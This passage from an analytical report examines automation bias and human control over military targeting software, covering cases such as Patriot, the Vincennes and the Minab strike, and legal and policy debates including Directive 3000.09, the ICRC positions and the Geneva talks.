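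The comparison is limited because it measures which source people prefer, not whether they catch its mistakes. An officer who approved nine out of ten bad strikes proposed by a human analyst and eight out of ten proposed by software would count as averse to algorithms, even though he approved far too many of both.

Australian officer cadets seemed to ignore software labels when deciding whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets short clips through the sight of a remote gun. In each clip, a stranger approached friendly troops carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet had to choose whether to fire. Labels in the style of recognition software were correct, incorrect or absent, which made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

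In one set of clips, the cadets did much worse when the stranger held a camera rather than a rifle, so help could have improved their decisions. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, a cadet watching the sharper footage had about a 93 per cent chance of deciding correctly about a person with a rifle, and 29 per cent about a person with a camera. Correct labels apparently didn't prevent those mistakes. Dobos and colleagues had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may explain why the cadets disregarded them. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

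None of these experiments suggests that soldiers blindly obey software. But the participants were fresh, judged only a handful of cases, and knew that their judgement was being studied. The results may not apply to a crew in its sixth hour of seeing correct labels.

### Patriot and the USS Vincennes

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On March 23, a Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew received no friendly reply to their identification signal and fired in what they took to be self-defence. On April 2, Patriot batteries reported a US Navy F-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not mean to fire. The system was in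 automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and got worse because units relied on the automatic settings by default. Breaking Defense notes that Patriot crews launched only 11 times in the war, so these two incidents were a large share of the launches. Friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even rare misclassifications were dangerous. A drone searching a wide area flags many wrong objects for the same reason.

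In 2004 the Army asked its Research Laboratory to investigate. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, General Michael Vane was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". The team examined documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. One of its two main themes was "undisciplined automation" during Patriot's development, which puts part of the blame on the designers.

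John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, blamed training as well. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that an automated system is in effect fully automatic in the hands of a poorly trained crew. The crew can still refuse to fire, but they don't know enough to recognise when they should.

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On July 3, 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The official American investigation supports a narrower claim, that the data Aegis recorded showed the aircraft climbing and sending a transponder code that civilian aircraft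 use, but crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military code. The investigators thought stress had led people to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

| | Patriot, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine showed | Friendly aircraft as enemy missiles | Correct height and transponder code |
| What the crew did | Relied on the classification | Reported something different |
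| What the crew expected | Missile attacks | An air attack |

The crew of the Vincennes misread the computer's answer. Nobody seems to have weighed it and decided to distrust it, so "aversion" describes the case only loosely. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so the captain depended on what others called out. A general instruction to trust the machine less would not have helped the passengers of Flight 655, though it might have saved the aircrews in 2003.

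CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. Hawley wrote in *Controlling armed robots* that, after 25 years, the Army was slowly backing away from Patriot's fully automatic mode.

### The school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. American forces were using Maven, a system with targeting software from Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The cause of the Minab strike is disputed.

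Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

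Several of these statements could be true together. Software can process an old record as its designers intended, and a person can then approve the result after checking it against the same record, which would show no disagreement. Whether automation bias played a part depends on what the people who approved the strike could see, what warnings they received and how long they had, none of which is public.

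In September, witnesses discussed the wider problem at a congressional hearing. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, quotes the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn, who said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Her warning is directly relevant to what it means for a person to approve an attack, but it isn't evidence of what happened in Minab.

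### Which remedies work

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets for pilots. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept control of the weapon release than when the computer did everything. They also tracked more accurately with either version than under manual control. The faster responses fit the meta-analysis, in which problems grew once machines began to choose actions, but they don't prove that a pilot would notice a wrong identification. Adaptive automation has also improved awareness in short simulations.

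Forced checks are well supported if they make the operator examine the evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. The aircraft experiments had such a check, since everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice. That may be one reason so few cadets followed wrong advice. A button marked "I have checked" would be much easier to add to a control station, but an operator can press it without examining the evidence.

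Checking the software's work properly takes time. If the camera operator and the software disagree about 26 of every 100 trucks, and rechecking each one takes 20 seconds, he spends nearly nine minutes on rechecks, which an operator with ten drones may not have.

Explanations measurably affect whether people accept advice. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap in acceptance between human and software sources. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good, and Romeo and Conti warn in their review that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The most useful explanation is probably one that the operator can check. For example, if a building's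 use had changed, the date of its latest picture would be more useful to him than a confidence score.

The evidence for training is mixed. The cadets' results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of training. A report for the Army Research Laboratory describes a unit that was preparing to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006, after the Patriot accidents. The unit was completing its training events, but soldiers and crews were not meeting their performance objectives, a problem that counting hours of instruction would not have revealed.

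Training is better if it lets operators see the automation fail. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who had met failures in training checked the software more thoroughly afterwards. The Defense Science Board listed operators' lack of trust among the barriers to autonomy and asked for training that would "explicitly build trust", but more trust would have been the wrong goal for a Patriot crew in 2003. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis gave participants training that included failures, so their results may be worse than a well-prepared crew's would be.

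Shorter watches help operators stay vigilant. In Mackworth's experiments, volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline in vigilance. The two soldiers could approximate this by changing seats every 30 minutes, although watching a camera picture gives little rest from watching instruments. Each change also hands control to someone who has not followed the last half-hour of flight, so the outgoing pilot would need to spend the first minute telling him about the extra power the autopilot has been using.

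## The decision to use force

The two soldiers' drone carries no weapon, so their last decision on a flight is what to report, whereas the last decision with an armed drone may be whether to kill. Under the law of war, anyone who plans or carries out an attack must tell military targets from civilian ones (distinction), hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and take feasible steps to reduce that harm (precautions). Nobody may attack enemies who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Roboticists, philosophers and governments disagree about whether armies should delegate these judgements to software, and about how much a person adds by approving the software's choice.

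### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for delegation in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He thought robots could eventually behave more ethically than soldiers, whose record is poor. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half would have reported a comrade for unethical behaviour. A robot doesn't tire, panic or seek revenge, so it can apply the same rules consistently, and it can react faster than a person. Because it has no life to protect, it can also wait for certainty before firing.

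That last advantage doesn't depend on machine judgement, because a pilot watching a truck from ten kilometres away is in no danger from it and can wait just as long as a machine could. But remote crews still get tired and angry, and delegating the decision would remove those weaknesses.

Arkin proposed to keep the robot within the law with an "ethical governor", named after the steam-engine governor. The governor is a program between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It works in four steps:

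1. It turns the sensor data into statements, such as "the target is a tank" or "the place is a cemetery".
2. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an order that requires the attack. Without one, the robot holds its fire even if the attack would be legal.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and picks the least harmful combination that would still destroy the target. If the harm exceeds a limit, which is higher for more important targets, it blocks the attack.

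Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in a simulation based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, in which American forces held their fire when they saw Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated aircraft found fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. The test showed that software can apply a rule once it has the facts. But the researchers had specified that the place was a cemetery and the people were fighters, and those facts are hard to establish on a real flight. Arkin expected such robots to work only in narrow roles, and he later supported a moratorium on them until they could match soldiers' conduct.

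### Context, blame and dignity

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued that a program like the governor solves only the easy part of proportionality, such as calculating that a smaller bomb will do for the same tank. It doesn't settle whether destroying the tank is worth the lives of the family next door. That depends on what the tank is about to do, what the commander is trying to achieve and what else he could try. In Arkin's design, somebody has to set the limit on civilian harm before seeing the family or the tank.

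Distinction has the same difficulty, because no sensor can detect whether a person is a civilian. The law defines civilians mainly as people who are not members of the armed forces, and they lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep. Surrender can also take many forms, such as raised hands, a white cloth or a crew walking away from its vehicle. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last 100 metres in 3.6 seconds, so if a man drops his rifle at that distance, the software must interpret the gesture and turn the drone away almost at once.

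Arkin could reply that a human pilot would have the same 3.6 seconds, and that people misjudge such situations too. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner although the ship's computer had recorded its altitude correctly. Comparing machines with real soldiers is fair, but it requires error rates for both in similar fights, and nobody has published such figures for machines that choose human targets. Relying on a machine's judgement is much easier to justify when the target is an incoming missile, which can't surrender and doesn't look like a civilian.

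The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) who would be responsible for a war crime if a machine had chosen the target. The programmer can point out he warned the army about the machine's limits. The commander can say he could not have predicted this particular choice. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

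The usual view is that the commander is responsible for the launch. If tests had shown that the software mistakes one bus in 50 for a military truck, and he sent the robot down a busy road, he was reckless. This view covers many cases, but not errors that nobody could have foreseen. Mechanical weapons can also fail in unforeseeable ways, for example when a bomb's fin jams. But an investigator can find a jammed fin, while a robot controlled by a neural network may kill the wrong person without having any defect that an investigator could identify. Arkin suggested that an operator should explicitly accept responsibility before each mission. That would settle who has to answer for the attack, but it would still be unfair to blame the operator for an error he could not have predicted.

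Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, objected in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. He compared this to courts, where a defendant is entitled to a human judge who can ask whether the rule fits the case. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, similarly argues in the summary of its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that delegating such decisions to machines diminishes both the moral agency of those who use force and the dignity of those they use it against.

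Defenders of delegation point out that a gunner who shells a wood doesn't consider each man in it either, which weakens any claim that armies already consider their enemies individually. Asaro's supporters can answer that the gunner could still refuse after hearing that refugees were hiding there. The remaining disagreement is about values. Suppose human crews killed ten civilians in every 100 attacks and machines killed six. Arkin would prefer the machines. For Asaro, the four lives saved would matter but would not settle the question, because how people are killed matters too. Until someone can show that machines would kill fewer civilians, an army doesn't have to choose between the two views.

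### Approval in a few seconds

Many governments promise to keep a person in the decision. But a person can approve every attack and still have little influence. Sharkey described five arrangements, in which a person does progressively less:

| The person's part | The software's part |
|---|---|
| Studies a target before starting any attack | None in choosing |
| Chooses from a list | Proposes several targets |
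| Approves or rejects | Proposes one target |
| Has a limited time to object | Chooses, then attacks unless stopped |
| None | Chooses and attacks |

He was already worried about the third arrangement, because a single proposal invites automation bias. It counts as "in the loop" nonetheless.

Maven supported more than 1,000 strikes in Iran in 24 hours. One officer approving all of them without a break would have had at most 86 seconds for each, and ten officers working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each. The real figures are not public, and planners may have studied some targets for months. An army therefore can't judge how much control humans had from their approval alone. It also needs to know how many people shared the work and what they knew beforehand.

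A better test is whether the person's decisions depend on the facts. Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, of which ten are wrong. An officer who approves everything stops none of the wrong ones. An officer who rejects ten at random stops one wrong attack on average, along with nine right ones, although his record makes him look careful. An officer in control would reject mostly the wrong ones. An army could measure this in exercises by mixing known false targets into the proposals and counting how many the officers reject.

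A few seconds can be enough to approve the use of force if the person has done the thinking beforehand, because most of his control comes from that earlier work. A drone pilot who has watched a truck unload shells for ten minutes needs only a moment to confirm the attack, and he knows more than an officer who studies an unfamiliar picture for a full minute. The captain of a warship under missile attack has only a few seconds, but he has already decided what his ship may shoot at.

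### Control before launch

If control can come before the final approval, a person might exercise it before launch by deciding what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that because users don't know exactly what an autonomous weapon will hit, or when, they must judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. That is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible strikes small.

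The longer a drone is allowed to search, the more its commander has to predict. If civilian trucks use a road at random, two an hour on average, the chance that at least one arrives during the search is about 10 per cent in three minutes, 28 per cent in ten minutes and 86 per cent in an hour. A commander who has just seen that the road is empty can reasonably expect it to stay empty for the next three minutes, but not for the next hour.

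The type of target matters because some objects stay military and others don't. Lawyers call a tank, a radar or a warship a military objective "by nature". A civilian bus becomes one by its use while it carries troops, and it regains its protection when they get off and it returns to civilian service. Software that recognises buses can't tell whether a bus is in military or civilian use. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives by nature, and to situations where no civilians are present. It would also require effective human supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon.

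According to the ICRC, armies already observe most of these limits. They generally use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. The drone attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have broken the limits on both the type of target and the location.

The ICRC wants a complete ban, not just limits, on autonomous weapons that target people, because a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment. It also wants to ban weapons whose behaviour users can't predict, including some that keep learning after activation. But an ICRC official quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) stressed that the organisation was not asking states to ban all autonomous weapons.

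Setting limits before launch can give a person more real control than a hurried approval, provided that the person knows the area and the limits are tight. But a tank remains a military objective by nature even while its crew climb out with their hands up, and neither a map boundary nor a list of target types will protect them. A person watching over a working link might be able to. Unless an attack is extremely urgent, it is therefore best to set limits first and also keep a person who can stop it.

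### Three American classes

The United States regulates these choices through Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. It covers armed systems in three classes:

| Class | What the weapon does | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
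| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, with an operator able to stop it before unacceptable damage occurs | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against objects |
| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further intervention after activation | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming |

Strictly speaking, operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon. The defensive exception applies to weapons such as the Phalanx guns on crewed ships. It also covers the defence of bases and uncrewed vehicles, provided an operator supervises the weapon and the targets are objects, not people.

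The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires three senior officials to approve a new one before formal development and again before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Just Security notes that there are no reports of the United States deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but that the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying them.

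In all three classes, the people in charge of the weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The rule doesn't require a person to approve each attack or to be in constant control.

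The Department of Defense does attach practical requirements to it:

- Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator.
- Trained operators must be able to see what the weapon is doing, understand which actions are theirs, and switch its functions on and off.
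- Lawyers must review the weapon, and the services must certify that operators have the training to use their judgement.

These requirements combine limits set before launch with supervision afterwards. Checking whether they are met is easier than defining "appropriate". An inspector can see whether a drone breaks off its search after ten minutes, and can ask operators which functions the software is controlling at a given moment. How much judgement is enough remains vague. Two commanders could both claim to have exercised judgement if one approved a search for "any truck" in an empty valley and the other approved the same search near a market.

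### A drone that changes class in flight

The classes describe whole weapons, but a crew can reassign functions during a flight. Suppose the two soldiers now have an armed drone with recognition software:

| Moment in the flight | Who chooses the target | The class that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot steers the drone into a truck by hand | Pilot | Probably none, because the directive excludes manually guided munitions |
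| The pilot locks on to a truck and software flies the dive | Pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| The pilot marks a convoy of four trucks and software picks one | Pilot chooses the group, software the truck | Semi-autonomous |
| Software searches an area for any truck while the pilot watches | Software | Operator-supervised |
| Jamming cuts the link and the search continues | Software | Autonomous, with nobody able to intervene |

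Between the last two rows, the enemy's jammer removes the supervision without anyone changing a setting. The drone might still formally count as operator-supervised, because that class depends on how engineers designed the weapon, not on whether the link works at the time.

When a weapon's functions can change, the Pentagon assesses it by everything it can do. A system with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the senior review, even if crews rarely use the autonomous mode. This rule makes sense for procurement because it stops a developer from hiding a dangerous mode behind a harmless one. It gives a pilot less guidance about which mode to use at a particular moment, so he has to get that from his orders and training.

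The 2012 version of the directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting new targets by itself if communications failed. The 2023 version omits that provision, but its definitions lead to much the same result, because a drone that selects new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and therefore needs the review. Still, designers could turn the older wording directly into lost-link behaviour, with the drone finishing an attack on a target the pilot has chosen but never starting another.

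The distinction between a specific group of targets and a type of target is also hard to apply. "That formation of tanks" is a specific group, while "any tank of this model" is a type. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one as members of the original group.

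Drones should probably not search for long for a tank that a commander has approved as a target, because the area it could be in grows with the square of the time. A tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour could be up to 2.5 kilometres away after five minutes, in a circle of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it could be ten kilometres away, in a circle of 314 square kilometres. Other tanks may be in that circle, perhaps including friendly ones. Software that recognises only the model can't tell which of them the commander approved, so in practice the drones would be looking for a type of target rather than a particular tank.

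Software updates also complicate approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Engineers can retrain some recognition models in a day. If every retraining needed approval from three senior officials, the drones' software would not keep up with the enemy's decoys. If none did, small changes could add up to a different weapon that nobody had approved. The Pentagon requires further testing after changes and wants developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly, but it does not specify exactly how large a change requires the officials to meet again.

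### The revision ordered in June

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version without publishing it. A law from late 2023 requires it to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but it can do so privately. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the only available guide to American policy.

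The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that an internal memo had set deadlines for working out the details.

CSIS wants the new directive to cover command software as well as drones and missiles. It argues that the decision to strike increasingly happens in programs that combine sensor data, select targets and assign weapons to them. An autonomous weapon would then be any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere.

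The two soldiers' drone illustrates the gap CSIS has in mind. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, so it does not apply to their aircraft, even if onboard software labels a vehicle and adds it to the shared map. Suppose another program then assigns a semi-autonomous drone to that position, and its pilot locks on to whatever he finds there. Each part complies with the rules, but software has done most of the target selection.

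The proposal is also ambiguous about which software the directive would cover. Under its formal definition, the directive would cover only software that can select and engage targets without a person, which excludes this whole chain because a pilot locks on. But CSIS also suggests including any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would cover the chain and perhaps also the software that plans fuel deliveries. Three senior officials could not review that much software. A workable rule might cover programs that propose or rank targets, and require less scrutiny when a person has the time and information to reject the program's suggestion. The ICRC has so far left such advisory software out of its definition of autonomous weapons.

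A company can also try to limit what an army delegates to its product. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the company sought a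 rehearing on October 13. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. The case is partly about who should set the limits of delegation. A supplier knows its software's weaknesses better than a commander does, but an army that depends on a supplier's consent can't be sure a function will be available when needed.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict some weapons and ban others, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

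A group of government experts worked on possible rules from 2024 to 2026. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), the experts were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025, when 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on the draft. The phrase resembles the American one, but the drafters added measures specifying how people should exercise that control.

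By July 2026 the draft also included a ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but objected to two omissions. The draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, and it no longer contained the restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed wording for both. The experts' chair told a United Nations committee that they had adopted their report by consensus on September 4. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter that favours a treaty, describes the final version as heavily watered down.

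In November, the member states held a review conference in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how the wording changed over the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the wording was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

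These changes matter because a protocol binds the states that join it, whereas an instrument might be only a non-binding declaration. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

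The Russian argument is partly right, since the rules on distinction and proportionality already apply to every weapon, as the ICRC agrees. But states disagree about what those rules require of someone who launches a drone without knowing what it will hit, and a new treaty could settle the disagreement with a definite limit on targets, area or time.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. These states could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban and could stay out of a new treaty too.

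Enforcement would be harder than for mines, because the same drone can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its settings. In 2021, UN investigators reported that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, had engaged retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer disputes this and says a person carries out the drone's precision strikes. By examining an intact drone, an inspector could establish what its software can do, but not necessarily what it did on a particular day, unless the drone kept a tamper-proof log.

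### Promises of human control

National policies use similar words for different kinds of human control. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepted that this involvement could mean either supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. A British officer could therefore comply by setting a boundary and launching a drone that nobody then watches. Ukraine's principle of keeping a human in the loop for combat decisions is stricter, but Ukraine has already departed from it in trials in Crimea.

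Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. According to the Chinese account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

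Both formulas are broad enough to cover almost any weapon in use. A person is "involved" whether he studies every target for an hour or just launches a drone and draws its boundary. China has also taken a narrow view of what should be illegal. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it after launch. By that standard, a drone that chose its own targets would be acceptable if its designers had included a way to call it off, and it might still formally qualify while an enemy was jamming the link.

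## Whether the shift is a milestone

More than a decade ago, the Defense Science Board suggested that delegating single functions would be a milestone. A milestone here means a change in how crews and commanders work, rather than a steady improvement in their equipment. Remote control was one, because it took the crew out of the vehicle. Delegation is less clearly one, since some weapons were already steering themselves towards their targets in the Second World War.

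### The case for a turning point

Others have used stronger words than the Board. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study from the American research centre CNA, Ilachinski (2017) wrote that the military was "on the cusp of a major technological revolution". Defense Secretary Hegseth spoke in September 2026 of an "autonomous and robotic revolution" that would affect equipment, doctrine and organisation. CSIS gives the most detailed reasons.

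One reason to call the shift a milestone is that it changes the operator's job. CSIS expects a person to set the goal and the machine to work out the route, find the target and choose how to strike it. A pilot who marks an area for three drones to search is doing what the Board classed as a team leader's work, regardless of rank.

Staffing is another reason. If a strike by one small drone takes three to six people, an army needs 30,000 to 60,000 people to carry out 10,000 such strikes at once. Having one operator for every five drones would reduce the number of pilots to 2,000, but the army would still need people to prepare explosives and approve attacks.

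Delegation also lets a robot keep working when it loses its link to the operator. This is probably the best of the three reasons to delegate, because remote control offers no good alternative. An army short of pilots can train more, but more pilots won't help a drone that can't receive their commands. A cable solves the problem only over short distances.

Some of the evidence for a revolution concerns remote control rather than delegation. CSIS reports that it took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue two airmen whose F-15E was shot down over Iran on April 2, 2026. That is a good reason to take crews out of aircraft, but the Predator had already done so. CSIS also reports that drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but most of those drones still have a pilot. According to Ilachinski, the Pentagon went from 163 unmanned aircraft in 2003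 to nearly 11,000 in 2013, and people were still remotely operating the vast majority of its robots in 2016. Unmanned aircraft can evidently transform a war or an air fleet before their operators delegate many cognitive tasks to them.

### Weapons that guided themselves

An essay in The Conversation argues that military autonomy is nothing new. It starts with the proximity fuse of the Second World War, which set off an artillery shell at a chosen distance from its target, and continues through laser-guided bombs and cruise missiles to the Reaper drone. The fuse is a weak example because it controls only when the shell explodes, and by that standard a landmine would be autonomous too. Weapons that search for their targets are better examples.

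On May 12, 1943, a British Liberator bomber caught the German submarine U-456 on the surface in the mid-Atlantic. WW2DB's *Mark 24 file photo* recounts that the submarine dived and the bomber dropped a Mark 24, an American torpedo codenamed FIDO, which guided itself to the submerged boat. Microphones around the torpedo's body picked up the submarine's propeller noise, and a simple circuit turned the rudders towards the louder side. The airmen had found the submarine, recognised it and chosen to attack it. The torpedo took over when they could no longer see the submarine, much as terminal guidance takes over when a drone pilot loses the video feed.

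German engineers also designed a homing torpedo, the T5, or "wren". According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, it was built to home in on noise at around 24.5 kilohertz, which matched the propellers of an escort ship travelling at 10 to 18 knots. It first succeeded in combat in September 1943. Ilachinski calls it in effect the first autonomously guided munition, but FIDO had succeeded four months earlier, and NavWeaps lists another German torpedo, the T4, as the first to home on noise. Allied ships responded by towing a noisemaker called Foxer, and the Germans improved the T5 so that Foxer would distract it less. Engineers in Ukraine are now in the same contest between homing weapons and decoys, but the weapons use images instead of sound and the decoys are inflatable tanks.

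Cruise missiles took over navigation. From the 1980s the American Tomahawk corrected its course by comparing the height of the ground below it with a stored map, but planners chose the target before launch. An anti-ship version could also search for a ship that had moved while the missile was in flight. The Israeli Harpy navigated and also found and chose a radar as its target. If the radar switched off, the Harpy could keep circling.

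| Weapon | What people decided | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO torpedo, 1943 | Which submarine to attack | Followed it |
| T5 torpedo, 1943 | Where to fire, and at what kind of ship | Homed in on a matching noise |
| Tomahawk against land targets, 1980s | The target and the route | Navigated |
| Harpy, 1990s | The area and the kinds of radar | Found, chose and attacked a radar |

The sceptics are therefore right that machines have been navigating, following and even choosing targets for decades. But engineers had fixed the division of labour between operator and machine in each of these weapons. A submarine captain could decide whether to fire a T5, but he couldn't let it steer while he went on choosing between ships, and he couldn't call it back. If delegation to modern robots is a milestone, it must be because they offer something these weapons lacked, such as a handover that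 people can reverse, recognition in cluttered surroundings, or a price low enough for mass use.

### A handover that people can reverse

Pilots of crewed aircraft have been switching autopilots on and off for about a century, and Aegis crews can change modes as the threat changes. Torpedoes eventually allowed this choice too. Germany issued the wire-guided T10 in 1944, but NavWeaps describes the results as unsatisfactory. The idea worked in the American Mark 48, which entered service in the early 1970s. The crew that fires it can steer it through a wire, let its own sonar take over, and intervene again as long as the wire holds.

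The Board described something broader, because the operator can choose among several functions on one machine. This flexibility is useful, but there is little evidence that it has changed warfare. Most experiments with repeated handovers used simulators or slow ground robots. In combat, the new function that has spread furthest is terminal guidance. Crews value it most when jamming has cut the link, but without the link they can't take the function back.

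### Recognition in a cluttered scene

A truck at the edge of a wood has no distinctive signal like a propeller's or a radar's, and with most older weapons a person had to recognize such targets.

The Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile, in service since 2005, could use its own radar to look for armoured vehicles within an area that the crew had set. In Afghanistan, British commanders were not willing to rely on this ability among civilians. British rules there required a person to identify the target, so the manufacturer added a laser seeker that let the crew point it out.

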